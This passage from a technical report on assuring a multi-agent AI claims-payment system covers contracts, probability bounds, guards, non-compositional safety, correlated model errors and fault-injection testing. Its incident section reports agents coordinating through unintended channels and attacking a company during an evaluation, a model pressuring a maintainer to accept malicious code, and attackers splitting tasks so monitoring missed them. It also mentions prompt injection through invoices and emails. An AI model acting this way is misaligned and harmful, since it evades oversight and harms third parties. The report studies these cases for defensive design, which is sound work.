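| Intake to assessment | Errors are rare in the policy number, date of damage, list of repairs and total | The file matches the documents | The assessment agent also uses the cause of the damage, which supplier A does not guarantee |
| Fraud check to assessment | The check stops at least 29 of every 30 forged invoices | The documents are genuine | The customer submits a real invoice with a forged photograph |
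| Assessment to payment | The assessment agent approves only what the policy covers | The approval record is genuine | Another program with access to the claims folder writes a record |

The insurer can repair the link between intake and assessment in two ways. Supplier A can extend its guarantee to the field that records the cause of the damage, which means more testing. Or supplier B can stop using that field and send any insurance claim that depends on it to an employee.

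A contract should also distinguish assumptions from triggers. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a refund agent guarantees that it will stay within the authorised limit, assuming that a policy service provides valid authorisation data. A customer's refund request is a trigger, because it creates an obligation while the agent runs. The insurer should make the same distinction in the contract for its payment agent. If the contract listed "an approval has arrived" as an assumption, the agent could pay anyone when no approval had arrived and still meet its contract.

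### Adding probabilities to the contracts

Supplier B assumes a correct file, but supplier A promises one only 9,997 times in 10,000, so the refinement between them is never strictly valid. For agents that make occasional mistakes, refinement has to be stated in terms of probability.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, set out the mathematics for a single agent. Their example is a robot in a care home whose plans pass through three layers of checks. One layer compares the plan with the user's instructions and the home's policies, the next checks that the robot is in conditions for which it is certified, and the last controls its movements. If G₁, G₂ and G₃ are the events that the three guarantees hold, the chain rule of probability gives

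P(all three hold) = P(G₁) × P(G₂ given G₁) × P(G₃ given G₁ and G₂)

This is exact, but someone has to measure how well each layer works after the earlier ones have succeeded. If only the separate probabilities p₁ to pₙ are available, a weaker result still applies:

P(all n hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)

This is because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the individual chances of failure. Neither formula requires the failures to be independent.

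Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the difference with three layers whose success probabilities are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Adding the failure probabilities gives 0.23, so the lower bound on system success is 0.77. If the earlier layers remove some of the plans that would have caused trouble later, the last two probabilities might rise to 0.94 and 0.96, and the chain rule then gives 0.857. Multiplying the original three figures gives 0.787, which is valid only if the layers fail independently.

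One weak layer limits the bound even when the others are strong. If the middle probability drops to 0.75, the bound falls from 0.77 to 0.62. Raising the other two probabilities to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

The sum is therefore still valid for agents that share a model. The insurer would be wrong to multiply the failure rates of the intake and assessment agents, because that assumes the agents fail independently.

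Estimating the probabilities is the harder task. Each step an agent takes depends on the previous ones, so the steps are not independent trials. When the provider replaces the model, the contracts can stay the same, but the suppliers have to estimate every probability again.

Bensalem and colleagues leave multi-agent systems as an open problem. Their first layer checks that one human user has authorised a plan, but no layer checks the messages that agents send each other. Another agent could mislead the robot with true statements chosen to suggest something false, without giving it any malicious instructions. The researchers propose an extra layer that traces every instruction back to a verified person, but they have not built it.

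*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) comes closer to the insurer's situation. It describes a test harness that records the messages and actions of several agents and checks them against contracts for single steps and for whole runs. The harness also introduces faults into outside services and shared memory, and saves each run so engineers can replay it. Such a harness could help the insurer find which agent broke its contract first, but it would not by itself supply the probabilities.

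### How many trials the insurer needs

The two formulas apply to any events, so the insurer can use them without the three-layer design. Supplier B's guarantee is conditional, because it gives a failure rate for correct files and genuine documents. The chain rule can handle this. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the highest rates at which the three agents fail when everything before them has gone right, then

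P(all three contracts hold) ≥ (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃) ≥ 1 − (f₁ + f₂ + f₃)

This works only if supplier B tests its agent on files like those that reach it. If the intake agent sends awkward documents to employees, the files that remain may be easier than the average insurance claim.

Suppose each of the three agents fails at most once in 1,000 insurance claims, the same rate as the insurer's target for the whole system. Adding the three rates gives a system limit of 3 in 1,000, which allows up to 300 unauthorised payments a year instead of 100. The product in the middle of the formula gives 2.997 in 1,000, which is barely lower.

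If the target is split equally, each agent may fail at most once in 3,000 insurance claims. Showing this by the 3/n rule takes about 9,000 failure-free trials per agent. But each test has up to a 5% chance of passing an agent that is worse than its limit. With three tests, the chance that at least one such agent passes could be as high as 15%, so the insurer could claim only 85% confidence in the total.

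For 95% confidence in all three limits together, the insurer can allow each test a third of the 5%, or about 1.67%:

n ≈ 3,000 × ln(1/0.0167) ≈ 12,300

The three agents then need about 36,900 clean trials between them, while 3,000 clean cases through the whole chain would support the overall target directly. An insurer that wants only the overall rate should therefore test the whole chain. Component testing, however, lets each supplier run its own trials before the system exists, and it shows which agent caused a failure.

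The equal split also leaves none of the allowance for forged invoices or faults between agents. In the insurer's real budget, the payment agent has the strictest limit of the three, 1 in 10,000, and needs about 30,000 failure-free trials to show at 95% confidence that it meets that limit. But these trials should be the easiest to run, because a program can generate the approval records and check the payments.

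The sum covers only those system failures in which some contract is broken. The full statement has another term:

P(unauthorised payment) ≤ P(some contract is broken) + P(unauthorised payment although every contract holds)

The last term includes invalid refinements, such as when the cause of damage is misread and no supplier guaranteed that it would be read correctly. It also includes failures that arise only from the agents' interaction. Testing the agents separately cannot bound this term, however many trials are run.

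### Relying on the agents or on guards around them

The insurer needs so many trials because its argument depends on how the agents behave, but it could reduce that dependence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and urge engineers to aim for the second. They would treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and have something outside each component check its actions while it runs. Engineers can explain exactly how a small conventional program works, which they can't do for a language model.

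Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this becomes harder as AI performs more of the system's functions. A guard that checks what a camera sees may itself need AI, in which case it should differ from the AI it checks. For general-purpose agents, even specifying a correct result is often hard. Their paper is a two-page position statement with no experiments, so it suggests a design direction but does not measure how much safety a guard adds.

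Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) developed a much stricter guard in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. The parties state in a formal language the conditions that must always hold. The agent runs in a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through approved tools. With each tool request, it must submit a mathematical proof that the action keeps the conditions true. The Airlock itself works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof with a small program, and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

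The agent has to cover everything it can't see. If C is the set of conditions, it must prove that

for every s and s′, if s fits what the agent can see and the action can lead from s to s′, then C holds in s′

Here s is a possible state before the action, and s′ is any state during or after it. The parties review a model of each tool in advance, and that model defines the states an action can lead to.

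In the researchers' example, a travel agency's AI agent books a trip for a family. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, and later tries to send the passport to an address from a malicious email. The Airlock rejects both requests because no valid proof exists for either, so it doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest or the attack.

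Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the conditions hold for every agent, including a hostile one, and they provide a version of their work in the proof-checking language Lean. The theorems depend on seven assumptions about the agent's surroundings, including that the proof checker is sound, that the tool models cover everything the tools can do, and that the agent has no route around the Airlock. None requires the agent to be honest or competent.

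Two of the assumptions connect the formal conditions to the real world. The Airlock's records must describe the world correctly, and the conditions must be sufficient for the safety the parties want. Either assumption could easily fail in the insurer's system. If the intake agent misreads $180 as $1,800 and the assessment agent approves it, the payment agent can still supply a valid proof that it is paying the approved amount. And if the insurer forgets to write a condition about withdrawn approvals, the Airlock will not check for them.

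The method suits the insurer's repeated payment. In the researchers' design, the payment tool records each instruction in a protected register before sending it, and nobody can delete the entry, even if the reply never arrives. The insurer could add the condition that each approval has at most one instruction. If a confirmation were lost, the payment agent could not then prove that a second instruction was allowed.

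Ciliberto and colleagues also join modules. A payment module and a booking module each come with guarantees about their tools, and these guarantees remain valid together if using one module's tool affects the other module only in ways that module already allows for. For example, a shop may charge for an earlier purchase while the agent is booking a hotel, so the payment module has to allow for charges that arrive when it is idle. This condition resembles a refinement in DNV's method. The work covers one agent under one contract, which fits the payment agent but not the whole chain.

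How much a guard can take over depends on the claim.

| Claim | What a simple guard can do | What the insurer still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| The system pays each approval only once | Keep a register of used approvals | Whether the register survives crashes and network faults |
| The payment does not exceed the approved amount | Compare two numbers | Whether the comparison covers every route to the bank |
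| The total in the file matches the invoice | Add up the lines, or read the total with separate software | How often the agent and the guard both get it wrong |
| The policy covers the repair | Reject repairs on a list of exclusions | Almost all of the assessment agent's judgement |

Adding a guard that reads documents may save little testing, because the guard has to be tested on errors that the agent really makes. Suppose the guard is separate software that catches 9 in 10 of the intake agent's faulty files. The agent could then produce 30 faulty files in 10,000, and only 3 would get through. Supplier A would need about 1,000 clean trials instead of 10,000. But to support the 9-in-10 figure, the guard would have to catch about 30 out of 30 known errors, and at the permitted rate it would take about 10,000 documents to collect that many. The insurer could plant artificial errors instead,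 but it would then have to argue that they resemble the real ones. If the guard used the same model as the agent, it might well catch the artificial errors and miss the real ones.

Guards can also stop valid payments, which makes it harder for the insurer to pay valid claims on time. Ciliberto and colleagues do not promise that an agent will finish its work. The insurer therefore needs evidence about the agents' competence whichever approach it takes.

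The insurer would do best to rely on guards to control payments and to spend its testing budget on reading and judgement. If the provider then releases a new model, suppliers A and B have to repeat their trials, but the argument that no approval is paid twice does not change.

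## Why safe components can form an unsafe system

All of the insurer's agents can meet their contracts while the system still pays the wrong person. Their combined permissions may allow an action that no single agent could take, or one agent's mistake may spread to the others. Two agents may share a weakness, so that the second doesn't catch what the first missed. The insurer has to address all three possibilities in the system-level argument.

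### Two permissions that are harmless apart

Suppose the insurer adds a service agent that answers customers' messages and updates their details, including their bank accounts. The service agent can't move money, and the payment agent pays only approved insurance claims, and only to the account on the customer's record. A reviewer who looked at each agent separately would probably pass both. But a fraudster could pose as a customer and persuade the service agent to replace the customer's account number with the fraudster's. The payment agent would then send the money to the fraudster, even though it paid the approved amount, paid it only once, and had a valid approval record.

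Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that separate checks can miss failures of this kind. The proof describes a system by its capabilities, meaning the things it is able to do, and by rules for which capabilities together make others possible. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything that can be reached from A. Formally, it is the smallest set C that meets two conditions:

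- C contains everything in A.
- If C contains all the inputs of a rule, it also contains the rule's results.

To compute the closure, an analyst starts with A, applies every rule whose inputs are all present, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. A is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule. In the insurer's terms, they are:

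- u₁: change the bank account on a customer's record
- u₂: pay an approved insurance claim to the account on record
- f (forbidden): send money to an account that the customer did not choose
- Rule: {u₁, u₂} → {f}

The service agent has only u₁ and the payment agent has only u₂, so the rule applies to neither of them alone:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Each agent is safe and the pair is not, which proves the theorem.

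The failure depends on the rule having two inputs. If every rule had only one input, anything the pair could reach would trace back to a single starting capability, and the agent with that capability could reach it alone, so checking each agent separately would be enough. Checking agents in pairs doesn't solve the problem. If f required a third capability that only a third agent had, the three agents together would fail the check even though every pair passed.

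### Testing a group of agents

For a larger group, the analyst pools the capabilities of all the agents and looks for a minimal unsafe set, meaning a set of capabilities that can reach something forbidden but no longer can if any one capability is removed. Spera proves that a group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include such a set. If the pool is unsafe, the analyst can reach a minimal unsafe set by removing capabilities for as long as the remainder stays unsafe. Extra capabilities never shrink a closure, so any pool that includes an unsafe set is itself unsafe.

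The insurer's minimal unsafe set is {u₁, u₂}. The insurer needs both capabilities, so it can't remove either, but it can change the rule. Suppose the payment gateway refuses to pay into a changed account until the customer confirms the change by text message. Reaching f now also requires u₃, the capability to confirm an account change on the customer's behalf. The insurer hasn't given any agent u₃, so the system looks safe.

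But the service agent can also update phone numbers. It could change the number first and have the text message sent to the fraudster. The analyst therefore needs another rule, under which the ability to change a phone number leads to u₃. The closure of the pooled set then grows in two rounds:

| Round | What the agents can do together |
|---|---|
| Start | Change a phone number; change a bank account; pay an approved insurance claim |
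| 1 | Also confirm a change in the customer's name |
| 2 | Also send money to an account that the customer did not choose |

The insurer could close this route by sending the text message to the old phone number, but it would still have to repeat the calculation whenever any agent gets a new permission, even if that agent has nothing to do with payments.

### What the theorem rules out

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have long known that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, and security researchers have studied attackers who combine permissions for decades. The paper's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents. Some of its other results are less reliable. One theorem implies that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns, but the three-capability example contradicts it. Adding u₂ to an empty set gains one capability, while adding it to a set that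 has u₁ gains two. The closure and the group test don't depend on that theorem, and their proofs are short enough to check by hand.

In the paper's main empirical result, Spera found joint dependencies in 42.6% of 900 multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks. A joint dependency is often harmless, as when a travel agent program needs both flight and hotel prices to find the cheapest trip, so the figure isn't the share of tasks that were unsafe. In the larger dataset, an automatic rule identified the dependencies, and people checked a 10% sample. Spera has a provisional patent on the verification method and so stands to gain if companies decide that separate checks are inadequate. That doesn't affect the proof, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat the measurements.

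The theorem refutes only the argument that the system must be safe because each agent passed its own check. It doesn't rule out arguments that examine the combined set, such as computing the closure of the pooled capabilities, which a computer can do quickly even for a long list of rules. The insurer's STPA control structure and refinement modules also cover the agents together. Component evidence is still needed to establish what each agent can do.

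The harder problem is that the closure contains only what follows from the rules someone wrote down. An analyst who forgot that the service agent could change phone numbers would have declared the system safe. Tools and permissions are fairly easy to list, but it is hard to list what a language model could talk a claims handler into doing. The closure also records only what is possible, so a combination that would succeed once in a million attempts counts the same as one that always succeeds.

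### When two agents miss the same forgery

Suppose the insurer has two agents check every invoice for signs of forgery, and each misses 1 forged document in 100. If their misses are independent, both agents miss the same forged document 1 time in 10,000. But if both run on the same model, and a certain style of fake letterhead fools that model, they may miss exactly the same documents, which engineers call common-cause failure. The pair then misses 1 forged document in 100, the same as one agent alone.

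Most real pairs probably fall somewhere in between. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, adapt a standard formula from reliability engineering, the beta-factor model. Let p be each agent's miss rate and γ the fraction of misses that have a shared cause. The shared miss rate is c = γp, each agent's remaining miss rate is r = (p − c)/(1 − c), and

P(both miss) = c + (1 − c)r²

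With p = 1 in 100, the formula gives these results:

| Fraction of misses with a shared cause | How often both agents miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

If a shared cause produces only 1% of the misses, the rate at which both agents miss almost doubles. The problem affects only arguments in which one agent backs up another, not the sum of failure rates along the chain.

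### Measurements of shared errors

Some designers still assume that errors are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) relies on agreement among repeated calls to a model, and treats their errors as independent if each call uses a different random seed. Measurements of real models give little support for this assumption.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested two agents running on the same small model on 6,000 retail and financial tasks, and scored the results with ordinary code. One agent failed 39.4% of the tasks and the other 37.2%. Both agents failed the same task in 36.3% of cases, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. When the second agent used a model from another company, both failed the same task in 33.1% of cases, compared with an expected 14.0%. Changing the model significantly weakened the association between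 the agents' failures but left most of it in place. When the models differed, whether they came from the same company made no reliable difference.

In that experiment the second agent received the first one's work, which may explain part of the overlap. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also found a strong association between agents that never saw each other's output. The models were small and failed often, so the insurer can't assume these percentages hold for a stronger model that rarely fails.

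Agents can also fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a Claude model judged the same teammate, and all three were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. A statistical model based only on accuracy and the difficulty of each case already predicted a ratio of 3.8 to 11.2. If an invoice is too faded to read, the insurer gains little by sending it to a different provider's model.

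Even a large and varied collection of models can all fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). Estimating this rate from the correlations between pairs of models gave only about 2%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems. Still, pairwise figures can be badly misleading, so an insurer with three or more checks should count how often all of them fail together.

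Models tend to agree when they are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. The insurer therefore can't treat two matching invoice totals as proof that the total is right, although a number read from a page can be wrong in more ways than an answer chosen from four options.

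Having several models vote doesn't necessarily help. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models extract hazard statements from saved web pages about chemicals, and kept each statement that a majority reported. The vote failed in 1 of 90 runs, while the best of the three models had no failures in its 90. Nine chemicals are too few to show whether the vote or the best model is more reliable, but the insurer would want better evidence before paying for three agents. The program that counts the votes can also fail, and adding more agents doesn't compensate for that.

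Choosing different models brings some benefit. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than other equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, but the largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions.

Giving reviewers different evidence may protect against forgery much more than using different models. In a simulation in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), a decision needed approval from two of three reviewers, who all relied on one faulty source. They made an unsafe decision 97.3% of the time with the same model and 96.8% with different models. With separate sources, the figure fell to 6.7%. The programmers built these relationships into the simulation, so the percentages don't predict what real agents would do, but the reasoning applies to the insurer.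 If two different models check the same convincing forged invoice, both are relying on the same false evidence. An agent that asks the repair firm whether it did the work, using contact details from an official register, might detect the forgery.

### How an error spreads through a group

The AI Village agents spent four days searching for an invented list of 93 contacts, which shows how an error can spread beyond its source. Claude Sonnet's empty file misled the other agents without anyone sending them a message, and Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. According to Reid and colleagues, each agent lost more than eight hours before a person stepped in. Using models from several companies didn't stop the error.

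Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, which would have distinguished Sonnet's file from a real export. The insurer could do the same in its claims folder. The case shows that telling the agents the truth may not be enough to correct them, though we can't tell from one case how often such errors occur.

Groups can also shift the judgement of their members. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) asked six models how far they agreed with 90 moral statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement was that people in a survival situation have a duty to share food equally with a stranger. Each model first answered alone, 12 times per statement. Groups of six agents then discussed the same statements for four rounds and could see each other's answers. The researchers told the lone models that they, too, belonged to a group, so that the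 only difference was the interaction.

One study compared each model alone with a group of its own copies, using both the original statements and reversed versions. Of the 12 comparisons, 6 showed a clear statistical difference and 1 was borderline. Most of the differences were small. The largest came from mixed groups judging whether harm is acceptable for a greater good, whose answers differed substantially from the average of their members' separate answers. Groups' answers also tended to move towards the ends of the scale.

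The result is weaker than it looks. The statistical tests treated each member's final answer as independent, although the members had just influenced each other, so small differences look more certain than they are. The models date from 2024 and 2025, had no tools, and answered questions with no agreed right answer. Still, the result gives the insurer a reason not to assume that a panel of agents will behave like its average member. Erisken and colleagues also found that mixed groups were the hardest to predict, even though such groups might reduce shared blind spots. The agents in the insurer's present chain do not discuss cases with each other. If the insurer later sets up a panel for doubtful cases, it could have each agent commit to an answer before seeing the others'.

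### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a review of three incidents in which groups of agents did real harm or tried to. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents coordinated through channels nobody had meant them to use, and some cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. They also used each other's discoveries, so some may have achieved things they could not have done alone.

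In the second incident, the UK AISI was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model also coordinated across separate test runs. In the third incident, in 2025, hackers used Claude for an espionage campaign by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless and giving them to different agents. Anthropic's monitoring missed the overall purpose, much as separate checks miss the insurer's stolen payment.

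Anderson concludes that safety properties often do not carry over from individual agents to groups, and that copies of a model may all go wrong in response to the same situation. A safety case that shows only that a model has no consistent harmful goal would not rule out these shared failures. Anderson also recommends that the monitor run on a different model from the agents, ideally one from a different family.

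The incidents show that such failures happen outside simulations, but they don't prove that the groups caused them. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for the evaluation and used models with fewer refusals. The agents that found each other had probably already been looking for ways to cheat. Investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote. None of the groups resembled a fixed chain of agents with narrow permissions. An insurer can reasonably treat its own risk as lower, provided it can show that its agents have no unplanned way to communicate.

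### The interaction claims in the insurer's case

The insurer's error budget allows faults between agents to cause up to 2 unauthorised payments per 10,000 insurance claims. The system case needs three further claims to support that figure.

| Claim | Wording for the insurer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe combination of capabilities | With the permissions in this release, the agents together cannot send money to an account that the customer did not choose | A list of every agent's capabilities, including those of office assistants with access to the claims folder; the rules; the closure of the pooled set |
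| Limited spread of errors | An error in the file for one insurance claim affects no payment on any other | Records of who created each shared file and from what source; trials of the full chain with planted errors |
| Limited dependence on shared parts | Two forgery checks both miss at most 1 forged document in 1,000 | A list of the models, prompts, data and services that the checks share; the results of both checks on the same forged documents |

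The calculations in the rest of the case depend on the claim about spread. Supplier A's limit on faulty files also limits unauthorised payments because each faulty file can cause at most one. If the assessment agent saved a misread price in a shared list and used it for every later insurance claim, that one error could cause hundreds of unauthorised payments. The insurer can prevent this by not letting the agents write to shared memory, or by having an employee approve each change they make to it.

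The claim about shared parts is the hardest to support. The insurer can't multiply the two miss rates, so it has to count joint misses directly. By the 3/n rule, it needs about 3,000 forged documents with no joint miss to support a joint miss rate of 1 in 1,000. At the rate assumed earlier, it receives about 300 forgeries a year, so a year with no joint miss would support only 1 in 100, which is no better than one agent working alone. Unless the insurer can make realistic artificial forgeries, it should claim 1 in 100 and no benefit from the second check. That still meets the budget, which requires the insurer to stop only 29 of every 30 forgeries.

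## Testing the assembled system for emergent behaviour

The insurer has to run the whole chain of agents to test whether unauthorised payments caused by faults between them stay within its limit of 2 per 10,000 insurance claims. Engineers who build robot swarms faced the same task earlier, because a swarm's behaviour comes almost entirely from interaction between the robots.

### AERoS, a process for robot swarms

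*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts AMLAS, the York process for assuring machine-learning components, to robot swarms. It keeps the six stages of AMLAS but treats interaction, instead of learning, as the source of difficulty. Its example is a swarm that collects, stores and delivers coats at events with 50 to 10,000 visitors. Each robot follows its own rules and reacts to its neighbours, and the swarm's overall movement results from this instead of being programmed directly.

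| Stage | Inputs | Outputs | What the argument has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The system's safety requirements; descriptions of the environment, the robots and the expected behaviour | Safety requirements for the swarm as a whole | The requirements cover the swarm's hazards in that environment |
| 2. Requirements | The swarm's safety requirements | Measurable limits, reviewed by an expert and tried in simulation | A swarm within the limits is safe enough |
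| 3. Data | The measurable limits | Rules for test data; limits on what each robot can know; a test environment, metrics and a log of assumptions | The tests represent the intended use and measure the right things |
| 4. Behaviour | The limits, the data rules and the test environment | Rules for the individual robots; a development log; internal test results | The robots' rules produce the intended swarm behaviour |
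| 5. Verification | The robots' rules, the limits and a set of test scenarios | A log of results against each limit | The swarm meets the limits |
| 6. Deployment | The verified rules; the system and environment descriptions; realistic operating scenarios | A log of expected differences between test and reality; results from the integrated swarm | The swarm still meets the limits on real hardware |

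Each stage ends with a GSN template that the developer fills in. Abeywickrama and colleagues print only the template for stage 1, so for the other five stages the last column gives the argument's purpose instead of its wording. They also have not carried a single example through all six stages.

Stage 2 is the most useful to the insurer. It sets limits for normal operation, for operation with stated faults and for the worst acceptable case. On a day without faults, the swarm must have less than one collision at more than 0.5 metres per second. If a tenth of the robots lose all communication, the number of such collisions may rise by less than 0.1%. At under one collision a day, detecting so small a rise would take a million days or more. An insurer writing similar limits should check that it could measure them. For example, "With the policy database offline, the system pays nothing" is easy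 to test.

The log in stage 6 is also worth copying. Before release, the developers write down how they expect real use to differ from the tests and which errors might follow. The insurer might record in its log that its test invoices came from a year without a major storm.

Other parts of AERoS depend on features of robots that language-model agents lack. A robot in the example can exchange data only with robots within 5 metres, which slows the spread of an error, while any agent with access to the claims folder can read a bad file at once. The swarm's developers can read every rule a robot follows and rewrite the rules in stage 4 until the swarm behaves well, but the insurer can change only the prompts, tools and links around a model it did not train. The developers also need emergent behaviour to deliver the coats, whereas the insurer would prefer to have none.

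### Testing one swarm in four ways

In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) later compared ways of testing a swarm. They had five robots fetch three coat carriers in a square arena 3.7 metres wide. No robot was allowed to enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time was allowed to enter an amber buffer around it. Each trial lasted 200 seconds.

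The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a detailed simulator that modelled friction and collisions, and 5 with real robots. They also used a model checker, a program that searches every state of a mathematical model for violations of a rule. Because the robots are identical, the model could count how many were searching, carrying or avoiding each other instead of tracking each one. This simplification would not work for three agents with different jobs and long text histories.

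All four methods showed robots blocking the fire exit, but to different extents. In the model built from the simple simulator's data, a robot was in the red zone in 14 of 200 time steps. This rose to 46 with the detailed simulator's data, and the real robots did worse than in either model.

| Average time per trial | Detailed simulator | Real robots | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s | 1.6 |
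| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s | 4.0 |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s | 2.6 |

These ratios are rough because there were only five physical trials. The cameras tracking the real robots lost them 10% to 21% of the time, for instance when a robot was under a carrier. The model checker's agreement with the simulators is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers filled its model with data from those simulators.

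The methods gave matching results for a failure common enough to appear within five trials. If the robots had blocked the exit in 1 trial in 1,000, the five physical trials would almost certainly not have revealed the problem. A few realistic trials can therefore refute a claim that a system is safe, but they can't show that its failure rate is low.

### Staged tests for language-model agents

Australia's Gradient Institute has published two reports with a procedure for language-model agents. The earlier one, by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommends four stages of increasing realism:

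1. Simulation and probing. The agents work through simplified scenarios that test how they coordinate.
2. Sandboxed testing. The agents face realistic constraints but can't affect anything outside the test environment.
3. Pilot. A small real deployment runs with extra safeguards and more human oversight than the final system will have.
4. Full deployment with monitoring.

If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier stage, the team has to find out why before it moves on.

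A simulation should use the real agents, with the prompts, tools, memory and guardrails they will have when deployed, because a small change to a prompt can alter how the group behaves. Reid and colleagues suggest rewording the prompts without changing their meaning and checking whether the group's behaviour shifts. They also recommend runs long enough for the agents' histories to affect what they do. A test that ended after one exchange would have missed the AI Village agents' search for an invented contact list, which lasted four days.

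Because agents' behaviour varies from run to run, the team has to repeat each simulation many times. Fault injection, which means causing a fault deliberately and watching what follows, finds rare failures faster than repeating normal conditions. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues recommend injecting faults wherever agents hand over work, retrieve information, use memory or call tools and outside services. Typical faults include a missing agent, a corrupted file, a late reply and conflicting results from two tools. The team then measures whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers from it.

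The 2025 report gives an example of amplification in an imaginary supply chain. The testers plant one wrong figure, 105,000 units, in a sales forecast, and the other agents buy materials, schedule overtime and book transport to match. The testers add up the resulting costs and time how long a human manager takes to trace the problem to that figure.

The insurer could divide the amount wrongly paid by the size of the planted error. If the intake file overstates an invoice by $100, a ratio of 0 means the system stopped the error and 1 means it passed the error on. A ratio of 40 might mean the wrong price had reached a shared list and affected 40 payments. Recovery needs a separate measure, because a system that rejects every damaged file stops all the errors but leaves customers unpaid. The insurer should also count how many of the affected customers still receive the right amount within five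 days.

Ordinary software can check the amounts. The team may want a language model to read the logs and find out why a run went wrong. Reid and colleagues advise checking that model's judgements against people's. The team has to repeat this comparison whenever the agents, their tasks or the judging model change.

### What fault injection has found so far

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, with three models and three ways of connecting the agents. Software placed between sender and receiver dropped, delayed, shortened, altered or replayed messages. Each faulted run had a matching clean run through the same software, so the researchers could separate the effect of the fault from failures that would have happened anyway. They checked that each fault had occurred, and excluded 318 of 16,200 planned faults because the run never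 reached the point where the fault would be injected.

Of the runs in which the fault occurred, 80.2% ended in failure. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the system carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. The silent share rose to 76.2% when the fault removed part of a message, but was zero when the last message before the decision disappeared entirely. The insurer should expect the same pattern. A missing intake file will probably halt the chain, but a file missing only its line about a warranty may go through to payment.

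In a simple chain like the insurer's, 3.3% of the faulted runs succeeded. When the agent that gathered the evidence also sent a copy directly to the final agent, 53.0% succeeded. The comparison favours the extra route because the researchers copied the evidence before they injected the fault. It still suggests that sending the assessment agent the original invoice along with the file could help the insurer. But the assessment agent would then also read any instructions a fraudster had hidden in the invoice.

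The insurer shouldn't use these failure rates in its own assurance case. Some runs with the right final answer counted as failures because evidence was missing. The effect of a fault also varied by task. With the extra route in place, altered messages caused failure in 99.6% of online shopping tasks but only 3.1% of programming tasks.

Tests with faulty tools support the same conclusion. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on 12 types of fault, with 10 trials of each. The agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 trials, depending on the fault, when a tool failed to run properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when a tool returned bad data. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, which is now old, so newer agents may do better.

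A larger model doesn't necessarily cope better with tool faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes tests on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. A harsh mix of mostly permanent faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion. The larger model still completed 91.1% of its runs, so a team that tracked only completion would have missed most of the damage.

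The insurer will probably have to write some of its own tests. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can inject faults into messages, model calls and tool calls, but not yet into memory or coordination, so it would not cover faults in the claims folder.

### When the other agents belong to someone else

If the insurer joins a platform where repair firms' agents send quotes, it cannot inspect those agents or copy them into its own sandbox. Reid and colleagues describe two ways to test the combined system.

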